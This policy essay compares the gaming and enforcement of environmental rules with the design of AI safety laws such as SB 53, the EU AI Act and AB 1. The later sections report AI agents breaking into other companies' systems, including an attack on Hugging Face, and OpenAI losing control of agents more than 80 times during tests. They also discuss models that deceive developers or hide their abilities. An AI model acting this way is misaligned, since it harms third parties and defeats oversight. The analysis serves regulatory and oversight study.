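The Clean Water Act puts stricter rules on livestock farms above a certain size, and EPA tightened those rules in 2003. For farms that fatten pigs for market, the threshold is 2,500 animals. *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size* (Sneeringer and Key, 2012) reports that the distribution of farm sizes was smooth around that threshold in 2002, but by 2007 it had a sharp break, with unexpectedly many farms just below 2,500 animals.

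*Going Half Hog* (Chicago Policy Review, 2012) reports that in nine major pig-producing states, 7.7 percent of the farms that would otherwise have had between 2,500 and 5,000 pigs stayed under 2,500 to avoid environmental regulation. Among new farms the figure was 10.5 percent, and in some states avoidance reached 23 percent. The original study, *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (Sneeringer and Key, 2011), attributes the avoidance mainly to new entrants. A farmer who already has barns for 4,000 pigs would lose money by emptying some of them, while one who hasn't built yet can choose a smaller barn.

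Even so, more than nine in ten farms did not avoid the rules, probably because staying small would have meant giving up the lower costs per animal of a larger farm. Volkswagen's cheating software, in contrast, cost almost nothing per car once it was written. A drafter can therefore expect the worst gaming where a company can change the measured quantity without changing its business, and the law needs much stronger checks there.

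An AI company can stay under a compute threshold by building on someone else's model. Suppose one developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and lets anyone download it. A second company uses 5 × 10^24 operations to train it further, making it much better at hacking. Training the finished model took more than three times the threshold in California's SB 53. But the law applies to a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The second company used only a twentieth of that amount, so it appears to fall outside the law.

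The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In this example, that threshold would be 10^26 operations, twenty times what the second company used.

Companies have good commercial reasons to build on existing models, and there is no published evidence that any company has done so to escape a safety law. Economists couldn't repeat the pig-farm study with AI developers because too few of them are near the threshold. A developer that falls below the threshold because better algorithms need less computing power isn't gaming the law.

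Legislators could count the original training compute against everyone who modifies a model, but this would treat a student who adjusts one on a home computer as a frontier developer. A better rule would apply only when both the finished model's total exceeds 10^26 operations and the company modifying it has added more than, say, 10^24. Some companies would then stop at 9 × 10^23, but they would have much less room to change the model.

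### Paperwork, wording and ignorance

Companies can game process duties by carrying out the required steps only as a formality, even though these duties contain no numbers to manipulate except deadlines. They can also write commitments so vague that nothing would breach them, like the promise in the previous section that senior leaders will "consider" further safeguards. A breach is even harder to prove if the company never writes down its judgements.

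A drafter can look for this problem by asking what evidence would prove a breach. If the framework said "we will not release a model if outside testers get past its safeguards within 40 hours of work", the testers' time sheets would be enough to prove one. The 40-hour limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but the company couldn't satisfy the promise by changing its mind. It could still change the framework, as SB 53 allows, so the law should at least require each model to meet the version in force when its tests began.

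A duty of care can discourage a company from looking for risks, because the company is responsible only for harm it could have foreseen. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise against tests that could reveal a serious risk. Courts limit this by asking what a reasonable company would have known. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have addressed the problem more directly by listing the rigour of a developer's investigations among the factors a judge should consider.

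Outside audits are the usual answer to empty paperwork, but they can also be gamed if the company chooses and pays the auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Each auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and sends a report to the factory and the regulator. The law had sensible safeguards. Auditors had to be technically qualified and recertified every two years, could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

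Factories nevertheless paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was less than proper measurements cost at most plants. Some auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it did little more than glance at them as a formality.

### An experiment with auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with Gujarat's regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits and randomly put about half under new rules for two years:

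- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical team repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones.

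Near the end of the experiment, the technical team made the same checks at a sample of factories under the old rules. At those factories, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading within the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, so they looked both compliant and plausible. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 80 percent.

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and were more honest under the new ones. The old rules were therefore the main cause of the old results, and a regulator that responded by looking for more honest auditors would have missed this.

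Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, probably because Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which could include closure, for factories far above the limit. Honest audits gave it reliable evidence to act on. If the regulator had never punished anyone, the audit reports would probably have become more accurate without any fall in pollution.

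The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped in the second year. They caution that the findings may not apply to other industries or countries. But the old system already had qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence, so those safeguards were not enough by themselves.

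### Testing cars on real roads

Within a week of accusing Volkswagen, EPA announced that it would add screening for cheating software to its checks. Europe went further between 2017 and 2019 by requiring new models to pass a test on ordinary roads with instruments attached to the exhaust. At first, the road limit for nitrogen oxides was about twice the laboratory limit. TU Dresden credits the road tests with bringing diesels into compliance after years of stricter laboratory limits had failed to do so.

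Yang, Rushton and Tate, in *Detected or not*, analysed 359,502 roadside measurements of passing cars in six European campaigns from 2021 to 2023. Diesels approved under the road test emitted so little that the instruments often couldn't distinguish their nitrogen oxides from background noise. In Milan, a typical car of this kind gave a reading of 0.1 grams per kilogram of fuel, while the instrument could reliably detect only 1.05 grams or more. This makes it harder to identify the few cars with broken controls.

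Road tests are much closer to real driving than the earlier tests were, but they still cover only specified conditions, and cars can behave differently outside them. *On-road emissions of passenger cars beyond the boundary conditions* describes tests of nineteen cars, both on routes that met the official conditions and in more demanding driving. For the diesels approved under the road test, emissions stayed low in some of the harder tests but rose substantially when the driver accelerated more aggressively.

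### Which remedies carry over to AI

The table turns these cases into clauses for an AI law. The figures in it are illustrations.

| What a company can manipulate | A clause that would make this harder | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The test | The regulator keeps some questions secret and replaces them for each model | Differences between any test and real use |
| The timing | Testers may examine any version in use, without notice | Changes that last only a few hours |
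| The place | The same duties apply to internal use and to products | Uses that nobody records |
| The number of samples | The company registers each official test before running it and reports every result; a missing result counts as a failure | Informal trials before registration |
| Its own size | Inherited computing counts once a company adds more than 10^24 operations | Modifications just below that amount |
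| The auditor | The state assigns and pays the auditor, and a second team repeats a fifth of the tests | Errors that both teams make |

Zou found that the pollution gap between unmonitored and monitored days shrank to less than 0.3 percent, too small to distinguish from zero, around monitors that ran one day in three instead of one in six. Changing the timing of tests should be easier for AI than for air, because computers can repeat many AI tests automatically. A regulator could run some of them every day on the version customers use. Unannounced spot checks are more realistic for laboratory trials with people or a long simulated attack.

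Road testing carries over only partly to AI. The equivalent is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of real use. If agents take unauthorised actions in 0.1 percent of test runs and 2 percent of comparable real tasks, the regulator has found a discrepancy like the one at Volkswagen, whatever its cause. But the tasks have to be comparable, and Anthropic's incident searches, described earlier, show how much the choice of transcripts changes the rate. Inspecting customers' records also raises privacy concerns that measuring exhaust doesn't. And records of past use can't show that a model would refuse to help with a catastrophe nobody has yet attempted.

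The Gujarat remedies are the most useful for legislators now, because Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 and lets each developer choose and pay its auditor. Brundage and colleagues want companies to disclose financial ties, accept standard terms that prevent shopping for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before staff move between a developer and an auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The Gujarat evidence suggests starting with payment, because the state already had several safeguards that didn't change who paid the auditor, and they failed. A legislature could collect a fee from every large developer and use the money to pay the auditors.

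Random assignment of auditors will be harder for frontier AI than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of factories and many firms that could measure smoke or waste water. Only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of them may already advise the developer or depend on its goodwill for access. If only three auditors are qualified and two have conflicts, only one can be assigned. The state could still choose the auditor itself, as California's AB 1 would by assigning evaluators to the largest companies.

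Repeat checks need fewer auditors. Suppose an auditor reports 50 test results and has falsified 5 of them. A second team that repeats 10 tests at random has a 69 percent chance of finding at least one false result. If only one result were false, the chance would be 20 percent. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model, its safeguards and the settings of each test, or it could attribute any difference to an update.

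The second team could not repeat a judgement in the same way, because two competent teams can read the same records and disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits and consider the top two not yet feasible. Only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Until that level is feasible, repeat checks can establish whether an auditor ran the tests and reported them honestly. To check judgements, the state could pay a second team to reach its own conclusion before seeing the first team's, and then publish both.

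## Working out what enforcement costs

Repeat audits, unannounced tests and court cases all cost money. The regulator's cost of showing a breach depends partly on how the legislature wrote the obligation. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow worked out when a precise rule is worth the expense of writing it.

### When a rule pays for itself

Officials who write a rule decide once what the law requires. Under a standard, companies and their lawyers have to work it out for each decision, and a court does so again if there is a dispute. Let W be the cost of writing the obligation, A the average cost of applying it to one case, and n the number of cases. Then:

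cost of a rule = W(rule) + n × A(rule)

cost of a standard = W(standard) + n × A(standard)

A rule usually costs more to write and less to apply, so it is cheaper overall when

n > (W(rule) − W(standard)) ÷ (A(standard) − A(rule))

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs $20 million to write, including research and lawsuits over it, and a standard costs $2 million. Each case then costs $20,000 under the rule and $320,000 under the standard. The rule costs $18 million more to write but saves $300,000 a case, so it breaks even after 60 cases.

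Sewage treatment passes this test easily. The United States has about 16,000 public sewage plants, so checking each one's monthly average means about 192,000 checks a year. If a numeric limit saved only $100 per check, it would repay the extra $18 million within a year.

Frontier AI has far fewer cases. Five developers that each release four models a year make 20 release decisions a year, so the rule in the example needs three years to break even. If the technology makes the rule obsolete after two years, the rule will have cost $20.8 million for 40 cases, compared with $14.8 million for the standard. Developers' conduct also varies, and if hacking, biology and internal use each need a separate rule, the legislature pays to write three.

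Kaplow counts a company's own decisions as cases, even if they never reach a court, which strengthens the argument for rules in routine work. Suppose each of the five developers runs 50 series of hacking tests a year. A simple rule about disconnecting the test network might cost $3 million more to write than a standard but save $20,000 per series in meetings and legal advice. It would break even after 150 series, or about seven months. By this reasoning, a drafter should write firm rules for what engineers do every week and leave rare decisions to a standard.

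When the stakes are very large, the cost of mistakes matters more than the cost of lawyers. Kaplow's analysis also includes the cost of mistakes, because people who can't tell what the law requires will sometimes guess wrong. Suppose that missing a danger costs $1 billion on average. If the rule prevents one more mistake per hundred cases than the standard, it saves an extra $10 million a case and pays for itself after two cases, but if it prevents one fewer, it loses $10 million a case and never pays for itself. A difference of one percentage point in either direction outweighs everything else in the example, and nobody can estimate the error rates that precisely. The break-even formula therefore works well for paperwork and test procedures, but poorly for decisions that could end in catastrophe.

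A standard can also become more like a rule as courts apply it, because other companies learn from each decision what the law requires. A standard that covers thousands of factories soon leads to a court case, but with five AI developers the first ruling could take years, and if the parties settle there is no ruling.

### What a prosecutor has to prove about a sewage plant

A discharge limit is cheap to enforce because the plant monitors itself, and the manager who signs its reports can go to prison for knowingly falsifying them. A lawyer can prove a violation by comparing a report with the permit.

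The Clean Water Act also imposes strict liability, so nobody has to show that the plant was careless. A manager who serviced every pump and still reported 31 milligrams per litre against a limit of 30 has broken the law. The plant has a narrow defence for exceptional events beyond its control. Otherwise, its good faith matters only when a judge sets the penalty.

In 2025 the maximum penalty was $68,445 per violation for each day. Courts have treated a breach of a monthly average as a violation on every day of the month, so a single breach in a 30-day month can cost a plant up to about $2.05 million.

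Citizens can also bring these cases. The fishing club downstream of the paper mill can get the mill's reports, give 60 days' notice and sue. If the club wins, the mill pays the penalty to the US Treasury and usually pays the club's legal fees. The club can't sue if the government is already pursuing the mill diligently, and in 1987 the Supreme Court ruled that citizens can't sue over violations that are entirely in the past. Even so, a small group can enforce a discharge limit without a laboratory, an inspector or a fish biologist.

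### Serious violations and rare penalties

Compliance has not been high, even though violations are easy to prove. EPA classifies the worst permit violations as significant noncompliance. A plant can fall into this category by exceeding a monthly limit for a common pollutant by at least 40 percent in two months out of six, or by sending its report more than 30 days late. In 2018, about 20 percent of plants with individual permits were in significant noncompliance. EPA and the states set out to halve that share and had cut it to about 9 percent by 2022.

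Many of the plants in this category had failed to send in reports, so part of the improvement came from better paperwork and data entry. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said in 2021 that EPA needed to do more to assess the quality of its compliance data and disclose its problems. Even so, roughly one plant in eleven was still in serious breach fifty years after Congress passed the act.

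Penalties are much rarer than violations. In 2009 the New York Times counted more than 500,000 violations of the Clean Water Act over about five years and found that fewer than 3 percent had led to fines or other significant punishment. Federal enforcement has since weakened further. The Environmental Integrity Project, a watchdog group, found that the Justice Department filed 16 civil lawsuits on EPA's behalf across all environmental laws in the year after January 20, 2025, 76 percent fewer than in President Biden's first year.

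A fine deters a purely profit-seeking company if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds what the company gains from the violation. If a violation saves a plant $10,000 and 3 percent of violations lead to a fine, the fine has to be more than $333,000. If the state fines the plant only $20,000, breaking the limit still makes business sense. But fines can also influence plants that weren't fined, as when the neighbours of the fined paper mills cut their own discharges.

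A numeric limit makes a violation easy to prove, but someone still has to decide to act on it. Many violators are towns whose residents would pay any fine through their sewage bills, and state officials are often reluctant to impose one. That reluctance remains whether the law sets a numeric limit or a general duty. Citizen suits reduce the problem because a private group, such as a fishing club, doesn't have to worry about upsetting town officials.

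### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

An obvious remedy is to inspect more often. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) with the same Indian regulator as in the audit experiment. They randomly assigned some of 960 industrial plants in Gujarat to a group that would receive about twice as many inspections. The regulator normally chose which plants to visit, but the researchers required it to assign the extra visits at random within that group.

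Compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors found more violations, but mostly small ones, and the regulator still kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Inspectors seldom found such plants on the extra visits. They found them more often when the regulator chose where to inspect, because officials already had a good idea which plants were likely to be the dirtiest.

To separate the effect of more visits from the effect of random selection, the economists modeled how the regulator chose which plants to inspect and fitted the model to the experiment. In the model, half the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may get ten. An inspection the regulator targets reduces pollution about three times as much as a random one.

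The threefold difference comes from the model, so it is less certain than the small effect of the extra visits. It also depends on officials using their discretion to find pollution. An official who takes bribes could use the same discretion to avoid the worst plants. Some random visits are therefore worth paying for as a check on the inspectors, even if those visits uncover less pollution.

An AI regulator has so few developers to oversee that it can visit them all, but it will have to choose which tests, models and records to examine because there are far more than it can review. A law that prescribed the same annual checklist for every company would take that choice away. A better law would require a small fixed set of checks and leave inspectors most of their time to follow up warnings from employees, odd test results and recent incidents.

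### Penalties and powers under the AI laws

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Unlike the Clean Water Act, the AI Act allows these fines only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently, which the Commission must also prove.

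In New York, developers have to register by January 1, 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) describes DIGIT, the new state office that will run the registration system, and a research centre at Binghamton that will evaluate models and help review companies' frameworks. A spokesperson would not say what the state would do to companies that fail to register.

| | EU | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
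|---|---|---|---|
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who brings a case | The Commission, through its AI Office | The attorney general only | The attorney general |
| Main powers | Demand information, test models, restrict access | Receive incident reports, subpoena records, sue | Register developers, receive incident reports, sue |
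| Staff and money | More than 125 people in 2025, for all of the AI Office's work | No dedicated inspectors; eight lawyers, besides the attorney general, on the OpenAI complaint | A new office and a $55 million research centre |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in yearly revenue and could gain $100 million by skipping a safeguard and releasing a model a month early. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if the fine were certain. The European maximum would be about $1.5 billion, which would deter the developer if the chance of having to pay it were more than 7 percent. The developer also has to consider its reputation, and a court order to stop work could cost it far more than the fine. But a legislator who wants the fine itself to deter should tie it to revenue or to what the company gained.

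The AI Office began by sending developers formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews reported on a more serious step, an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers dispute whether the act covers these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). One difficulty is that the act's duties for general-purpose models apply to those placed on the European market, but one of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released anywhere.

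No fines have been publicly recorded so far under SB 53 or the EU's duties for general-purpose models. This is unsurprising in the EU, where the Commission could not impose fines before August.

### An alleged breach of SB 53

The first public allegation that a company violated SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for models with that rating to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

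To win in court, the attorney general would have to prove three things.

1. **The framework required the safeguards.** OpenAI said they were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.
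2. **The model met the condition.** If OpenAI's reading is right, someone has to show that the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI has no definitive test for this, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, and concluded that the model did not. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already come top in measurements of how well models complete tasks on their own.
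3. **The safeguards were missing.** Most of the evidence would be inside the company.

An allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its compliance would also raise the question of whether its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, because SB 53 excuses such statements. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

Showing that a sewage plant broke its permit can be as simple as comparing a limit of 30 with a reported value of 31. In this dispute, OpenAI wrote the obligation, chose the tests, ran them and interpreted the result. A court might still side with the Midas Project, but it would need experts on both sides and access to internal records to decide whether OpenAI had followed its own document. In Kaplow's terms, SB 53 cost little to write because it left the content to developers, and the state now faces the cost of working out what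 they promised.

The problem returned in July, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes several experts who thought the models had crossed the framework's "critical" line. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that line until it had specified adequate safeguards. But the line refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it is unclear whether the flaws the models exploited were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about the line and said it would publish a technical report after a review. A clearer framework would have set the test in advance, for example by treating any unplanned break-in to an outside company's systems as critical until an outside reviewer decided otherwise.

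### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

When California did sue, it relied on older laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. Under the first, the state can win by showing that OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public. To prove a public nuisance, it has to show that OpenAI unreasonably and substantially interfered with a right that the public shares, such as the safe use of computer networks.

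The state says the attack lasted about two and a half days, involved hundreds of agents and was foreseeable, because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It contrasts this with OpenAI's public assurances of secure test environments and constant monitoring. It also says that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days afterward, and that OpenAI later admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests.

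*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. Other labs having the same problem wouldn't make OpenAI's precautions reasonable, as the 1932 ruling against the tugboat company without radios shows. But it could make it harder for the state to show what a careful lab would have done differently.

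Collecting evidence has been slow. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). According to the complaint, the company replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A water regulator investigating a similar question would already have had years of monthly reports.

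The possible penalty is hard to predict because it depends on how a court counts violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each one. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. But courts can count each misled customer separately, and a million customers would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion. The state is also asking for a court order against the risky testing, which may matter more to the company than either sum.

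In August a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI, in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), that they intended to take "decisive action" to protect their citizens. Florida had already sued the company in June over the safety of ChatGPT.

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, so private groups have less power under it than under the Clean Water Act. In November four nonprofits instead sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Private plaintiffs under that law must show they lost money or property, and they can't collect civil penalties. The fishing club faces neither limit in suing the mill, and it doesn't have to persuade a judge that the mill's conduct was unfair.

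A legislature could make some AI cases almost as cheap to prove as sewage cases. SB 53 requires a report after an incident that meets its definition, so the state may hear nothing if the company fails to notice the incident or reads the definition narrowly. A sewage plant has to report every month, even when nothing has gone wrong. An AI law could require a developer to report each month how many test runs it carried out and in how many of them the model reached a computer outside the approved list. Zero would be a valid answer, but a missing or false report would be a violation. The law could then impose strict liability for any unapproved connection, with a small penalty if the developer reported it promptly and a large one if somebody else discovered it, because strict liability without that difference would give developers a reason not to look for such connections.

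### Who checks the developers, and who pays

Monthly figures are only useful if someone can check them. *SB 813* (2026), a July staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a bill that would create a seven-member state commission to write standards for AI auditors. Auditors would check a system against a minimum standard based on existing law. An auditor with demonstrated expertise could also become an "independent verification organization", which would assess whether a system goes well beyond that minimum. A companion bill, AB 1405, would set up a registry of auditors, and SB 813 would take effect only if AB 1405 also became law.

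Under SB 813, following the commission's standards would be voluntary, and a company would not be liable merely for failing to meet one. The state would pay for the commission. The bill defines an auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party, so the company that orders an audit would normally pay for it. The commission could write procedures for suspending auditors who have conflicts of interest or file false reports. Similar threats did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest while the factories they audited chose and paid them.

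Business groups objected that seven people can't know enough to set standards for every use of AI, from health care to power grids. In a letter about AB 1405, they called the market for AI auditing "virtually non-existent". That is a fair description today, but a market probably wouldn't develop if nobody required or recognised the audits. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. If all of them introduce these audits, the few qualified evaluators will be able to charge a great deal.

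Under AB 1, the bill of December 7, the largest companies would no longer choose their own evaluators. The state would assign evaluators to work inside any developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about it. Mowshowitz notes that the California Department of Justice, which would have to enforce much of the law, is a co-sponsor.

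An evaluator inside the company could look at raw test records when a warning arrives, instead of waiting months for a subpoena. That would make both a process duty and a duty of care cheaper to enforce. It would also let the state target its checks, as the Gujarat regulator did.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept its own inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. It moves them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the staff, and it recovers nearly all of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. But on-site inspectors don't help much if they are examining the wrong activities. Dozens of federal examiners were working inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion.

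Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1 specifies who would assign the evaluators but not who would pay them. To use invented figures, if five companies each had six evaluators, at $600,000 a year per evaluator for salary, equipment and security, the total would be $18 million a year, or $3.6 million per company if the fee were equal. That is 3.6 percent of the research budget of a developer just past the $100 million threshold, and 0.04 percent for one that spends $10 billion. A fee proportional to research spending would be fairer, and it would raise more money as the companies and the work of checking them grew.

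| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company that wants the audit | The state for the standards; normally that company for the audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a list of licensed verifiers | The developer |
| AB 1 | The state | Not specified in the author's summary |
| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund |

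Some developers say they would accept a change in who pays. In a policy framework published in June and quoted in the committee's analysis, Anthropic suggests government funding or a shared pool to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. Brundage and colleagues would add a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies and can revoke their registration. Congress funds that board mainly through compulsory fees on public companies, so a company can't cut off the money by choosing a different auditor.

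## Keeping the obligation up to date

An obligation can be easy to check and cheap to enforce and still fail because its numeric limit is out of date. Congress anticipated this problem and wrote review deadlines into environmental laws, but EPA has often missed them by decades.

The Clean Water Act requires EPA to review each industry's discharge limits at least every five years and to revise them where appropriate. In 2022 the Environmental Integrity Project, a watchdog group, examined the limits for all 59 regulated industries. It found that about two thirds had not changed in more than 30 years, and 17 dated from the 1970s.

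| Limit | Review the law calls for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US industrial discharges | At least every 5 years | About two thirds were over 30 years old in 2022 |
| Lead in US air | Every 5 years | 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre from 1978 to 2008, then 0.15 |
| Arsenic in US drinking water | A new limit by 1989; since 1996, a review every 6 years | 50 micrograms per litre from 1942 until EPA adopted 10 in 2001 |
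| EU techniques for textile plants | An update within about 8 years | The 2003 document lasted until 2022 |

The European Union has the most regular procedure of these. For each industry, national officials, companies and environmental groups collect emissions data from plants and agree on the best available techniques and the range of emissions that plants using them achieve. When the European Commission publishes new conclusions, national authorities have four years to update existing plants' permits to match, so nobody has to argue over reopening each one. Textile plants have until late December 2026, more than 23 years after the previous document for their industry.

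### Why revisions stall

Evidence takes time to assemble, and by 2008 EPA counted more than 6,000 studies of lead published since 1990, many of which found harm to children at exposures scientists had once thought safe. But EPA's staff had already suggested considering a stricter limit in 1990, and the agency kept the old one while it worked on other sources of lead. It completed a new review only after an environmental group and residents near a lead smelter in Herculaneum, Missouri, sued in 2004 and a judge set a deadline. Keeping the old limit did less harm than it might have, because removing lead from petrol had already cut the lead in American air by more than 90 percent.

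A regulator can also look for the wrong evidence. EPA's limits on industrial discharges are based on what treatment technology can achieve, but in 2012 the Government Accountability Office reported that EPA chose which industries' limits to reconsider mainly by ranking how hazardous their discharges were. At that stage EPA didn't check whether better treatment equipment had appeared, so an industry low in the ranking could keep its old limit even if cheap new equipment would have halved its pollution.

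Lawsuits can force regulators to revise a limit, and can then delay the revision. Power plants were still under discharge limits from 1982 when environmental groups sued over the delay in updating them. EPA tightened the limits in 2015 but postponed some of the new ones in 2017. In 2019 a federal appeals court struck down two parts of the 2015 revision as too weak. EPA loosened other parts in 2020 and tightened them again in 2024, and the next administration moved to postpone the deadlines.

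With arsenic, the delay was largely political. Congress told EPA to set a new limit by 1989, but EPA missed the deadline. In 1999 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, told the agency to lower the limit as promptly as possible. EPA chose 10 micrograms per litre in January 2001, in the last days of the Clinton administration. Two months later the Bush administration suspended the limit, citing the cost to small towns, and asked for another scientific review. The reviewers found higher risks than EPA had estimated, so the administration kept the limit of 10, and suppliers had until 2006 to meet it. More science would not have settled the choice of 10, because EPA considered 3 feasible but rejected it as not worth the cost.

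In all these cases the old limit stayed in force while officials argued, so they faced few consequences for delay. An expiry date does little to change this. A discharge permit lasts five years, but if the plant applies for renewal in time, the old permit usually continues until the regulator issues a new one.

Congress reversed the default in a 1984 law on hazardous waste. If EPA missed the deadline to set treatment standards for a type of waste, companies could no longer put that waste in landfills, so industry now wanted EPA to finish. EPA issued the last scheduled set of standards in May 1990, the month they were due. A drafter who fears delay can learn more from this law than from the five-year reviews.

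### Rules against loosening a limit

A regulator can also weaken a limit that should have stayed as it was. Since 1987 the Clean Water Act has generally prohibited renewing a permit with weaker limits than before. Suppose the paper mill's permit allows 30 milligrams per litre and officials now think 40 would be enough. They can allow 40 only if an exception applies. For example, there are exceptions for a mill that has changed substantially and for one that installed and properly ran the required equipment but still missed 30. Officials can also correct a technical mistake or act on new information that would have justified 40 in the first place, though a change of policy doesn't count as new information. Even with an exception, the new limit can't be weaker than the current national limit for the industry or cause the river to violate its water quality standard.

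Drinking water law has a simpler rule that any revised limit must protect health at least as well as the old one. In 2025 EPA wanted to drop limits it had set the year before on several "forever chemicals". Instead of revising them, it asked a federal appeals court to cancel them, arguing that it had followed the wrong procedure when it set them. Environmental groups called this an attempt to get around the rule.

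A rule against loosening limits suits pollutants that scientists have studied for decades. In a new field, some initial limits will be too strict, and officials who know they can't loosen a limit later may start with a lax one or avoid setting any. An AI law could still include such a rule, but it would need a broad exception for new evidence.

### The 10^26 threshold after three years

The main number in American AI law has aged much faster than these limits. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations for reporting to the government, which no known model had then reached. California's legislators put the same figure into the vetoed SB 1047 and then into SB 53. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, said that more models could cross the threshold over time and warned of "scope creep".

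On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less compute than the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and in some cases far less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, summarises the statement. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which California's definition also counts.

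The threshold matters even for a company that SB 53 already covers. The duty to publish a report with each new model applies only to models above the threshold, as does most of the definition of a reportable incident. A developer with one very large model can therefore release a smaller, equally capable one without publishing a report.

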